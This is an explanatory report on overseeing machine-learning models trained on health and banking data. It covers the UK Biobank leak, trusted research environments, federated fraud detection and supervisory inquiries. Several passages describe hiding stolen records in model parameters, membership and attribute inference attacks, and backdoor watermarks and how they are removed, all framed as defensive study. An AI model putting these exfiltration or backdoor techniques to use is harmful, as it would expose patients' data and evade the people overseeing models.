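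Neural networks can memorise some of their training records, even though they do not store them as a list. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. In its oversight committee's report on a data leak, UK Biobank (2026) warns of a "reasonable prospect" that somebody could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce those data.

A dishonest researcher can also hide records in a model. Computers often store a parameter in four bytes, and changing the last byte alters its value by at most about 0.003%, which hardly affects the model. A model with a million parameters therefore has room for a megabyte of stolen data. At 100 bytes per patient, that is 10,000 records, one hospital's entire contribution. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov demonstrated this method in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017). Checkers can defeat it by overwriting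 the last byte of every parameter with random values before release, but this would not stop another of the paper's methods, which trains the model so that its answers to made-up inputs encode the records.

A check for personal data also does not cover how a model will be used. The dosing model could pass every privacy test and still harm children at a clinic that ignores the model's licence.

### The GRAIMATTER recommendations

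GRAIMATTER, a British research project, published recommendations in 2022 for TREs that are deciding whether to release trained models. Four of the recommendations directly concern oversight.

The project wants researchers and TRE staff to discuss the risks early, when the researchers apply for data. At that stage they can easily choose a type of model that does not store records, and decide whether the model has to leave the TRE at all. After six months of training, the researchers will resist starting again.

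Staff should also store a snapshot of the whole pipeline, including the data, code and model. To test whether a model behaves differently on the patient records it was trained on, they need to know exactly which records those were and which comparable records the researchers set aside.

Controls on the model itself reduce what someone could learn from it about the patients in its training data. Researchers can require each branch of a decision tree to contain a minimum number of patients, such as 20, or add random noise during training to get differential privacy. These controls still work after export because they are built into the model. They can also make the model less accurate, particularly for unusual patients.

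Query controls keep the model on a server and set rules for who may send it questions, how often, and how precise the answers are. For example, the server might return "5 mg" but withhold the model's confidence of 97.31%, because precise confidence figures help an attacker work out who was in the training data. Query controls stop working if anyone gets hold of the model file, but until then they also produce the log that an overseer needs to watch for misuse.

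### Testing a model before release

GRAIMATTER's researchers also developed a free software package for these checks, now called SACRO-ML. It includes adapted versions of common training programs that warn researchers about risky settings, such as very small branches in a decision tree, and check whether anybody has altered the model since training.

The other part attacks the finished model and reports how well the attacks worked. One attack, membership inference, tests whether a record was in the training data. Another, attribute inference, tries to fill in a missing fact about a patient. Suppose an attacker knows everything in a patient's record except whether she has diabetes. The attacker tries both answers and keeps the one that best fits the model's output. If this works for 70% of patients outside the training data and 71% of those in it, the model has mostly learned how diabetes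 relates to the other facts. If it works for 95% of the training patients instead, the model is leaking information from their records.

The average can hide serious leaks, because a model might protect 9,990 patients well and expose the ten most unusual ones. A checker should therefore also look at the patients for whom an attack works best. A model that passes has resisted only the attacks somebody tried, and better ones may appear after it has left the TRE, which is rarely a concern with tables.

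### What TREs allow at present

UK LLC, the environment for long-running population studies, lets researchers train models inside if the method is scientifically appropriate, ethically approved and safe against data disclosure. It does not let any model out, whatever its type or purpose, because participants' sensitive data could accidentally leave inside the model's parameters. It encourages researchers to share their code within the environment so that another team can train the same model there.

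This makes monitoring fairly simple. All copies of the model are in one place, and the operator can stop their use at once, as NHS England did when it paused Foresight. But nobody can test the model on patients from another country or use it in a clinic, and UK LLC acknowledges that researchers want to do both.

UK Biobank's rules rely more on researchers. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* requires a trained model's outputs to follow UK Biobank's guidance on minimum numbers. For public websites that display summary statistics, the minimum is 100 participants in each cell. That rule is clear for a table, but a dosing model returns a single number with no participant count. In the same rules, UK Biobank asks researchers to describe a model's parameters when they publish their findings. Given the oversight committee's warning, UK Biobank will have to decide how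 detailed such a description can be before it amounts to releasing the model.

Some environments accept an assurance about a model instead of testing it. When researchers want to import a model trained on sensitive data, HIC Services may accept an existing agreement, a demonstration that the model contains no individual's data, or a formal statement that it contains none. A statement is quick to obtain, but the person who signs it may not know what the model has memorised.

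### UK Biobank records for sale

UK Biobank shows how an operator can keep logs on a central platform and still miss what leaves it. When it opened to researchers in 2012, approved teams downloaded the data to their own computers and promised to delete them at the end of the project. From 2021 they could also work on UK Biobank's Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service hosted in Britain. In mid-2024 the platform became the usual way to access the data, and UK Biobank stopped most downloads of participants' records.

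UK Biobank marked its own files as non-downloadable, but researchers still had to take out their results. If someone changed a file of participants' records and saved it as a result, the platform would let it through. Nobody checked the outgoing files, so UK Biobank relied on training and a contract to prevent this. medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026) pointed out that UK Biobank claimed to run a TRE "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody independent had assessed whether the platform met the Five Safes.

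On 14 April, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that its data were for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. One advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. The records had no names or addresses.

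Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments intervened, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. An independent risk expert appointed by the oversight committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have known without the email. UK Biobank already had controls for finding its data in public places, and a contractor searched the internet and the dark web, but none of this had raised an alert about the listings. The company that runs the platform also looked for unusual downloads, but only after they had happened.

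In two of the three instances, the lead researchers told UK Biobank that someone outside the project had used a registered researcher's account. The person was a postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital and a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital. The platform's log would have shown an approved account working on approved data. Extra login checks, which UK Biobank had introduced after earlier alerts, offer little protection if the account's owner helps. A clinic's query log has the same weakness, since an approved doctor could let someone else use her login.

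UK Biobank could not verify much of this. Its account relies heavily on the institutions involved, and it does not know who the sellers were or what they wanted. When the committee reported in June, staff had only begun to review the platform's archived logs, which go back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete.

### Matching the records to a project

UK Biobank was more successful at tracing the records once it had samples. It gives each participant a different code number in every approved project, according to one of its procurement documents. The same person might be 1044821 in one project and 5530917 in another. This is probably how analysts could identify a project from a screenshot of a few rows. For the listing with all 500,000 participants, staff posed as buyers, obtained screenshots and traced them to the Second Xiangya Hospital's project.

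Another listing included a screenshot of code numbers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital's lead researcher contacted the seller, examined the dataset and replied that it was not the one his project had received. UK Biobank then analysed the dataset and found that it had supplied the data to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained why the listing showed code numbers from one project and the seller provided data from the other. A match therefore identifies the project that received the data, but not necessarily who leaked them or how.

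Matching did not conclusively link a later sample to any project. An informant sent UK Biobank the dataset on 25 April and alleged that MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, was using participants' records without permission. Analysts did trace a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to Soochow University. In general, anyone who wants to defeat this kind of matching can delete or replace the code numbers, and the measurements that remain may be the same in hundreds of projects.

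### Copies that UK Biobank cannot recall

UK Biobank closed the platform to everybody on the morning of 23 April. An operator can do this when all the work happens in one system, but UK Biobank could not cut off access to the copies that researchers had downloaded.

About 1,500 institutions had permission to download UK Biobank data before the change in 2024. About 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed deleting their copies, and about 200 others had exemptions to continue downloading. Another group may have taken data off the platform against the rules, but UK Biobank does not say how large it is. Some copies also spread by accident when researchers publish participants' data along with their analysis code on sites such as GitHub.

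PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* describes a known weakness of sharing copies of data, which is that technical controls and real-time monitoring no longer reach them. Confirmation of deletion does not solve the problem, because an institution can sign it and overlook a backup. The agreements allow UK Biobank to audit institutions, and the committee recommended auditing a selection of them based on risk. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre calls the end of downloads the most important change.

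The case is only a partial parallel for models, because the people involved leaked records and there is no evidence that they trained or misused a model. Selling participants' records was plainly forbidden, whereas the same dosing model might be used properly at nine clinics and improperly at a tenth, so an overseer who finds a copy has to find out how people are using it. The platform also lacked the output check that many TREs have, so the leak is little evidence of how often such checks fail. The case is most similar when it comes to recall, because ten clinics that have installed the dosing model are in the same position as institutions that downloaded data. The hospitals would depend on the clinics' word that they had complied.

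### What has happened since

UK Biobank at first expected to reopen the platform in early May. In April its chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring for suspicious behaviour. A size limit makes it hard to take out whole datasets, but a file that records yes or no for each of the 500,000 participants needs only about 63 kilobytes, less than many graphs. The hidden megabyte in a model with a million parameters would not make the file any larger.

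The committee decided on a stronger condition, that the platform should stay closed until every outgoing file went through an output check. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased return from September, when researchers would be able to work on the platform but not download results. Later in the year, staff would check some results by hand, and by early 2027 software would do most of the checking. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts first had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the bodies that supply health records had to approve the plan. UK Biobank was also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources, which would give it a chance to stop suspicious models before they entered the platform.

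Access had not returned by the end of September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that on 22 October Collins wrote that an independent security company had approved the platform. UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the national health data controllers. On 26 November, the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what they would be able to take off the platform. The invitation does not make clear whether anybody had regained access by then.

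### Marking a model so that its copies can be traced

UK Biobank could trace leaked records because each project had its own code numbers. Copies of a model normally carry no such identifier. If the ten hospitals all receive the same model file and it turns up at an insurance company, they can recognise it by its hash but cannot tell which of them passed it on. If the insurer trains the model a little further, the hash no longer matches.

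A model fingerprint survives small changes to the model better. The owner looks for inputs on which the model behaves unusually, such as invented patients for whom it recommends 10 mg while most other dosing models recommend 5 mg. If a suspect model gives the same odd answers, it probably derives from the owner's. Fingerprinting does not require altering the model, but every hospital's copy has the same oddities, so the fingerprint cannot identify who leaked the model.

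To tell the copies apart, the owner has to watermark each one slightly differently. Suppose the hospitals choose 20 invented patients and keep them secret. For each patient, a copy recommends either 5.01 mg or 5.02 mg, and each hospital gets its own pattern. Twenty such choices allow 1,048,576 patterns, so a match on all 20 would be very unlikely by chance. But a system that rounds doses to whole milligrams would erase the watermark. Two hospitals could also compare their copies, find the differences and average them out.

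*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), by Adi, Baum and colleagues, proposed a sturdier watermark, a backdoor trained into a neural network so that it gives chosen wrong answers to a secret set of inputs. This is risky in a medical model, because a real patient might resemble one of the secret inputs and get a wrong answer. The hospitals could reduce the risk by using impossible patients, such as a man aged 170 who weighs 3 kg, but software that rejects impossible values would then block the watermark test too. An overseer who checks models for hidden behaviour would also need to know about the watermark, or she might report it as an attack.

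Watermarks have not stood up well to deliberate removal. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested a range of watermarking schemes for image classifiers against many removal methods and found none robust in practice. This suggests that watermarks are most useful against careless leaks, where nobody has tried to hide the source. They would still be worth having, since UK Biobank's analysts learned a lot from sellers who had left the code numbers in.

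Marking each hospital's copy of the model individually also causes problems in federated learning. The hospitals may compare hashes in each round to check that a dishonest server has not sent them different versions. If each copy has its own mark, the hashes will differ, and the hospitals can no longer tell a harmless mark from manipulation. They could train on an unmarked model and mark only the finished copies, but any hospital could then leak the unmarked version from the last round.

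An overseer can test for a mark only if she can examine or query the suspect file. The people selling UK Biobank's records advertised them on a public website, but an insurer using the dosing model on its own computers would give nobody a reason to look.

### Oversight after access, and its cost

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the UK Biobank case to argue that reviewing researchers before they get access is no longer enough. They want continuous governance, in which oversight lasts as long as the data is in use and is stricter where the risk is higher, with logs tied to accountable institutions. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, goes further and calls for an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with sanctions. It also warns that remote access cannot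 fully prevent misuse by authorised users.

UK Biobank already required every institution to file an annual report confirming that it complied with its agreement and that everyone with access was registered. Staff also checked the names on published papers against the list of approved researchers. Neither measure revealed the unregistered people who were using their colleagues' accounts. More such reports would add work with little chance of catching the next case. Checking outgoing files, inspecting logs and visiting a few institutions unannounced would be more useful, because these checks do not depend on what an institution chooses to declare.

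However, UK Biobank estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 350 of the 28,582 researchers it emailed when it closed the platform. The automatic system should need fewer people, but its procurement timetable puts completion between April and June 2027, later than the dates UK Biobank has given researchers.

The closure has already seriously disrupted research. UK Biobank stopped calculations that were in progress, and researchers wrote to it about thesis deadlines, conference papers and funded projects that were at risk. It extended all projects by six months and waived storage charges during the closure. It has also paused the addition of new data until the first half of 2027 (UK Biobank, *When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026). Patients are affected too, because findings about their diseases will arrive later.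 By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the leak. Many of the others may be worried, but most have evidently not concluded that the research should stop.

An operator could therefore assign its human checkers to the exports that software checks least well. A program can count the people behind each cell of a table, and most exported results are probably simple enough for that. A trained model needs a person who can run attacks on it, with access to the stored pipeline, and who asks where the model will run afterwards. If that person is not satisfied, the operator can still let a clinic use the model by keeping it on the operator's own server and having the clinic send queries. This protects the model file and gives the operator a log to inspect if the clinic later starts treating children.

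## How financial supervisors examine pooled and federated models

A bank's supervisor, the public authority that licenses and inspects it, can order the bank to hand over customer records, models and internal documents, whereas a hospital consortium's auditor usually needs permission to look at patients' records. Finance therefore shows how much an overseer with strong legal powers can learn.

The law often stops banks from sharing customers' data with one another. *Project Aurora*, a 2023 report by the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists data protection, bank secrecy and competition law among the obstacles. Another is the ban on "tipping off", which forbids a bank to reveal that it is reporting a customer as suspicious. This ban directly affects training, because a bank's past reports are the obvious labels for teaching a model to recognise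 suspicious payments.

Suppose five banks in three countries train a model to flag suspicious payments. A supervisor in one country may be able to read every record at two of the banks and none at the other three.

### Rules for banks' models

From 2011, American supervisors judged banks' models by guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which also supersedes a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine learning, such as a fraud detector, but not generative AI.

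Under the new guidance, a bank should have a model validated, normally before first using it. The validators examine the design, including the choice of data, and compare the model's outputs with what later happened. They need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The guidance does not call for a record of data lineage.

When a bank buys a model, it may not receive the supplier's code, data or methods. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the data behind the model and keep checking its results. Each of the five banks would be in a similar position with a federated model, because it would know its own training data but have to take the other four banks' data largely on trust.

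The guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

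The EU has no single equivalent. Its Capital Requirements Regulation covers the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Banks must check that the data going into these models are accurate, complete and suitable, and the data must represent the bank's actual borrowers. The European Central Bank also expects the large banks it supervises to be able to trace important risk data back to their source. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks' use of outside technology suppliers since January 2025. If a service supports a critical function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

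The AI Act's duties on training data will cover credit scoring models, which the Act classes as high-risk. The Act exempts fraud detection models from that category, although they are among the models that banks most want to train together.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital, and they cover those banks' other models too. The authority expects a bank to show that its training data suit the purpose, contain no inappropriate bias and comply with privacy law. A bank should also make sure that a supplier's model has been validated to the same standard as the bank's own. This is hard for a federated model unless the other participants agree to answer questions about their data.

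### The Apple Card inquiry

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. Goldman Sachs approved applicants and set their credit limits. In November an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar gap. Many people suspected that the bank's algorithm discriminated against women.

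The New York State Department of Financial Services then reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained data on the bank's decisions for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its analysts used regression, a statistical method that compares people while allowing for differences in such things as income and debt, to test whether women got worse terms than men with similar finances.

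Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the department found no unlawful discrimination, intentional or otherwise. Goldman Sachs could also explain its decision in every complaint the department raised, citing factors such as credit scores, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. But the department criticised the bank's customer service, because staff had been unable to explain decisions and customers initially had to wait six months to appeal against their credit limits.

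Access to so many records made the test much more precise. Suppose credit limits have a standard deviation of about $5,000 among people with similar finances, and half the applicants are women. With 400,000 applicants, the margin of error for the average gap between women and men would be about $31 either way. With 400 applicants, it would be about $980, so the complaints alone could not have settled the question.

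But the regression could not establish whether the credit characteristics were themselves fair. If a man and a woman both have a score of 700 and both get a limit of $8,000, the regression finds no difference between them. If women's scores are lower on average because earlier lenders gave them fewer chances to build a credit history, the regression treats the resulting lower limits as justified. The department acknowledged this problem and gave the example of payday loans, which are small, expensive short-term loans. Lenders don't typically report the ones that customers repay, but unpaid ones often appear in credit files. A model trained on those files cannot count the unreported repayments in a borrower's favour.

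The department also warned that lenders test new models on past lending data, which may reflect old discrimination. Its report does not identify the past data that Goldman Sachs used. It also does not explain how the analysts knew which applicants were women, even though American lenders generally may not ask credit card applicants their sex. The inquiry is therefore good evidence that a supervisor with central records can test a model's decisions, but it reveals little about auditing the data that shaped the model.

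### The same inquiry for a model trained across banks

Federated learning makes almost no difference to this test. If Goldman Sachs had trained its model with nine other banks, the department could have run the same regression, because it needed the applications and decisions, which belong to the lender that uses the model, wherever the training data are stored.

A complaint about all ten lenders would be harder to investigate, but the supervisor would not need to pool their records. If each bank had 40,000 applicants and ran the same regression on its own data, the margin of error at each would be about $98. Averaging the ten results would reduce it to about $31, the same as for one pool of 400,000. This works only if all the banks define income, debt and credit limits in the same way and infer applicants' sex by the same method. A supervisor with access to the records could repeat the calculation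 at one or two banks to check that they did it honestly.

Keeping the ten banks' results separate also has an advantage. If women at one bank get $300 less than comparable men and there is no gap at the other nine, the average gap is only $30, which is within the margin of error. The $300 gap would be obvious in that bank's own result. Someone analysing pooled records would also have to compare the banks to find it.

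Finding out where a bias came from would take much more cooperation. The department would need a list of the participants, the exact model version, the training program and each bank's influence on the result. Each bank would also have to examine its own past lending, for example by comparing the limits it gave to women and men who later repaid equally well. If one bank looked suspicious, the department could ask for a version of the model without that bank's contribution.

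Legal authority would probably be the hardest part. In 2021 the department supervised about 1,500 banks and other financial institutions, including Goldman Sachs's bank, which had a New York charter. If ten banks had trained the model together, the department would have needed nine other institutions to cooperate, and some would have had no legal duty to answer its questions. Many of the biggest American banks have federal charters, and other participants might be abroad. The inquiry also needed help from Apple, which was not a bank, because for a few months Apple had given Goldman Sachs the purchase histories of some applicants with little credit history who agreed to share them. The department found no violation in that programme.

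### Project Aurora

Fraud and money laundering give banks a stronger reason to combine data than lending does, because criminals move money between banks. Suppose a launderer deposits $45,000 in cash across five banks, $9,000 at each to stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold, and then sends all the money to an account at a sixth bank. Each of the first five banks sees one deposit and one transfer, and the sixth sees five transfers but not the cash deposits behind them, so only someone with all the records can see the whole scheme.

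The BIS Innovation Hub tested how much a wider view of payments helps detect money laundering. It used artificial data covering two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with 29 financial institutions in six countries. The Hub planted laundering schemes in the data. Some split cash into small deposits, and others passed money through several layers of accounts. It compared conventional fixed rules, applied at each institution separately, with machine-learning models under four ways of combining data.

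| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules at each institution | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| One pool in each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| One pool for all six countries | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools linked by federated learning | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning among all institutions | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

These figures are approximate. In the report's own summary, the two federated arrangements do less well, finding about twice as many launderers as the rules did.

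Federated learning among all the institutions found more launderers than the national pools but was much worse at avoiding false alerts. Industry estimates suggest that 90% to 95% of conventional alerts are false. If 950 of a bank's 1,000 alerts are false, reducing false alerts by 40% leaves 570, while reducing them by 80% leaves 190. False alerts matter to customers because banks sometimes close the accounts of innocent people who look risky.

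Federated learning also missed many of the links between launderers. The first five banks can use it to train a shared model that flags a $9,000 cash deposit followed by an immediate transfer as suspicious. But each bank still applies the model only to its own payments, so none of them can see that the five transfers are connected.

The researchers in the experiment first tried to encrypt all the pooled data with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting them, but the encrypted data were too large to process. They instead encrypted only the details that identified people and added random noise to the payments. These protections modestly reduced the share of launderers the best model found in the cross-border data, from about 80% to about 75%.

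All these results concern catching criminals. The BIS Innovation Hub did not test whether an overseer could find false labels, trace a wrong alert to one institution, or establish which data a model had used. Artificial data would have suited such a test, because the researchers knew the true status of every account. They could have had one institution label 50 launderers as honest customers and asked an auditor to identify that institution. The report warns that criminals or corrupt employees may try to tamper with shared data, but leaves liability, audit and assurance for later work.

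The experiment also made detection easier than it would be in practice. Every institution recorded its data in the same format, nothing was missing, and the patterns of laundering did not change. Real banks can label only the launderers they suspect, so a model trained on those labels may miss the same people the banks miss. The BIS Innovation Hub has announced a second phase of the project, but does not appear to have published results from it.

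### The Dutch banks' joint monitoring

Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) tried pooling real payments through Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), a company they set up in 2020. Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light* reports that together they handled 9.8 billion transactions a year. In the pilot, they combined a year's transactions in a single batch. According to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead With Joint Transaction Monitoring*, they also planned to build one screening model in place of five.

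This could have made the supervisor's job easier, with one model to examine and one place to look for its data. It also meant that a private company would analyse the payments of millions of people who had done nothing suspicious. The Dutch data protection authority had strongly opposed legislation to allow such monitoring on a larger scale.

A Dutch newspaper reported in February 2024 that TMNL could not continue in its existing form under the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (Mondaq, *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire*). The banks reached the same conclusion and decided in July to wind it down (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, called the decision "premature" and drew attention to criminals' cash that goes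 towards wages in industries such as parcel delivery and construction (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*).

Most of the regulation does not apply until July 2027, which partly supports the unit's complaint. The regulation also lets banks form partnerships to exchange information, but largely about customers who appear to present a higher risk, so it does not generally permit pooling everybody's payments. In its *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), the consultancy Projective Group is more hopeful, saying that the new rules leave more room for cooperation than TMNL had.

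TMNL closed for legal reasons, so its closure is not evidence that joint monitoring failed to catch criminals. No supervisor appears to have published an examination of the shared model. Such an examination would have been the best available evidence on overseeing a model trained on real payments from several banks.

Federated learning might have avoided the central pool, but not every legal problem. Model updates can reveal information about customers, and banks that want to investigate a scheme together eventually have to exchange names or account numbers. The banks would also have lost much of TMNL's main benefit, the ability to follow money from one bank to the next.

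### Swift's federated trials

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions, tested federated learning with 13 banks and other institutions, using ten million artificial transactions. Swift (2025) reported that the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. In a separate experiment, participants checked information about suspicious accounts with one another in real time, without training a shared model.

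"Twice as effective" is hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the underlying detection rates, which might have risen from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. It also does not give the number of false alarms, although reducing them was one of the pilot's stated aims, according to GTR's *Swift signs up major banks to AI fraud prevention pilots*. A model can usually catch more fraud by flagging more payments, so the result is incomplete without that number.

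Google Cloud, Swift's technology partner, says the design combines federated learning with confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments. These environments could help a supervisor verify which program combined the banks' contributions. However, Swift's announcement does not mention a supervisor doing this, or any attempt to find a participant that supplied bad data.

Swift planned a second phase with more participants and real transactions. No results from it appear to be public. Daly and colleagues mention other groups' federated systems for training fraud detectors on banks' data, but it is hard to find public evidence that competing banks use a federated model to screen real payments every day.

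### Singapore's platform and data-sharing environment

Singapore dealt with the legal problem by changing the law in May 2023. Its parliament authorised the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, to set up and own a platform where banks can share information about suspicious customers (Central Banking, *MAS launches AML data-sharing platform*). The platform, COSMIC, opened on 1 April 2024 with six large banks. Sharing was voluntary in the first phase (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*), and the law includes protections for confidentiality and for legitimate customers.

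Banks use COSMIC daily to exchange information about cases, but it is not a model trained on everyone's payments. If bank A notices that a company's invoices look false, it can warn bank B or ask what B knows. The platform initially covered three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

Fintech News Singapore reports that the banks have filed additional suspicious transaction reports and closed many accounts as a result. MAS announced in 2026 that it would add more banks and more types of crime within two years. MAS recognises the risk that banks will drop customers unnecessarily, but the Fintech News article gives no figures for wrongly closed accounts. The number of closures alone doesn't show whether the accounts belonged to criminal networks or to groups of innocent businesses that several banks found suspicious.

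MAS has also begun a trial that comes closer to a trusted research environment (TRE). Five banks are combining transaction records to train models that detect scams, with help from the police and the government's technology agency, according to a summary of MAS's 4 May statement in MLex's *Singapore central bank pilots cross-bank AI to detect scams earlier* (2026). According to FX News Group's *MAS partners with banking sector on POV harnessing AI*, MAS provides a secure environment for the data, and the banks contribute past transactions with account numbers. A consultant quoted in Singapore Law Watch's *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI machine learning* expects the combined data to reveal patterns "invisible to any one institution acting alone".

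The project uses hashing, which can replace an account number with a code so that analysts can match payments to the same account without seeing the number. A plain hash would give weak protection, because a computer that tries a billion numbers a second could test every ten-digit account number in ten seconds. The banks can prevent this by adding a shared secret key before hashing, as long as the analysts don't have the key.

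By November 2026 the banks had begun pooling data, and MAS was due to start a study of a shared detection system in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). There appear to be no published results yet on how many scams the models catch or how anyone checks a trained model before it leaves the environment.

Secure environments for financial data already exist. Germany's central bank, for example, lets approved researchers analyse confidential banking data under controlled conditions and checks their results before release. These environments were developed for statistical research, and there is very little public evidence on machine-learning models trained in them, much less than for health data. A bank supervisor setting up such an environment would probably learn more from the health TREs' rules on exporting models than from anything in finance.

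### Who answers for a federated model

Each bank generally answers to its own supervisor for how it uses a model, even if it saw only part of the training data. EU law is unusually explicit about this for capital models built on pooled data. A bank that uses data from several institutions must show that the pool is representative of its own customers and that the other institutions rate borrowers in a similar way. It remains responsible for its rating system and must understand it well enough to monitor and audit it. The principle applies easily to federated fraud detectors, although the provision was not written for them.

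However, being responsible for a decision does not give a bank the information it needs to explain it. Suppose bank A freezes a florist's account because the shared model gives her payments a high risk score. The model learned to do this from the records of bank E in another country, where an investigator had wrongly labelled dozens of flower importers as launderers. Bank A can show its supervisor the florist's payments, the score and the employee's decision to freeze the account, but not the importers' records, which it never had. Bank E has those records but made no decision about the florist and may never hear of her complaint.

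The company that coordinates the training may not be able to explain the score either. European audit rights might let a supervisor inspect its offices, but the company holds only the banks' model updates, or only the sums of those updates if the project uses secure aggregation.

The banks should therefore agree by contract, before training starts, that each will keep a frozen copy of the data and labels it used, give the coordinator a hash of it, and answer questions from the other banks' supervisors within a fixed time. Where the law prevents a bank from answering directly, its own supervisor could examine the records and pass on the conclusion. In the florist's case, bank E's supervisor would need to report only that the labels were wrong, without naming the importers.

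Protected hardware could support these promises. Daly and colleagues describe Intel's OpenFL, which is designed to run each participant's training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The server can check which code a participant ran before accepting its update. A supervisor could then rule out a changed training program fairly quickly and concentrate on the labels, which the hardware does not check.

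Somebody also needs the authority to stop the model at all five banks. Under the American guidance, each bank should consider the risk that models relying on the same data may fail together, but only within its own organisation. With a shared model, a single error can freeze innocent customers' accounts at all five banks on the same morning. Each supervisor might see a modest rise in complaints at its own banks, and nobody would see the total unless the supervisors shared their figures.

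When a public body owns a platform, as MAS owns COSMIC, it is much clearer whom to contact. But MAS also supervises the banks that use COSMIC, and it provides the environment for the scam trial. If it later runs a shared model, it will have a stake in the success of the system it is supposed to examine, so an outside auditor should have access to the model and its logs.

A bank that cannot get satisfactory terms from the other participants can still treat the shared model like a product from a supplier that won't show its data. It can run the shared model beside its own and, before freezing any accounts, have staff review the customers the two models disagree about. In the United States, this would be sensible practice under the 2026 guidance, but the agencies would not criticise a bank merely for not doing it.
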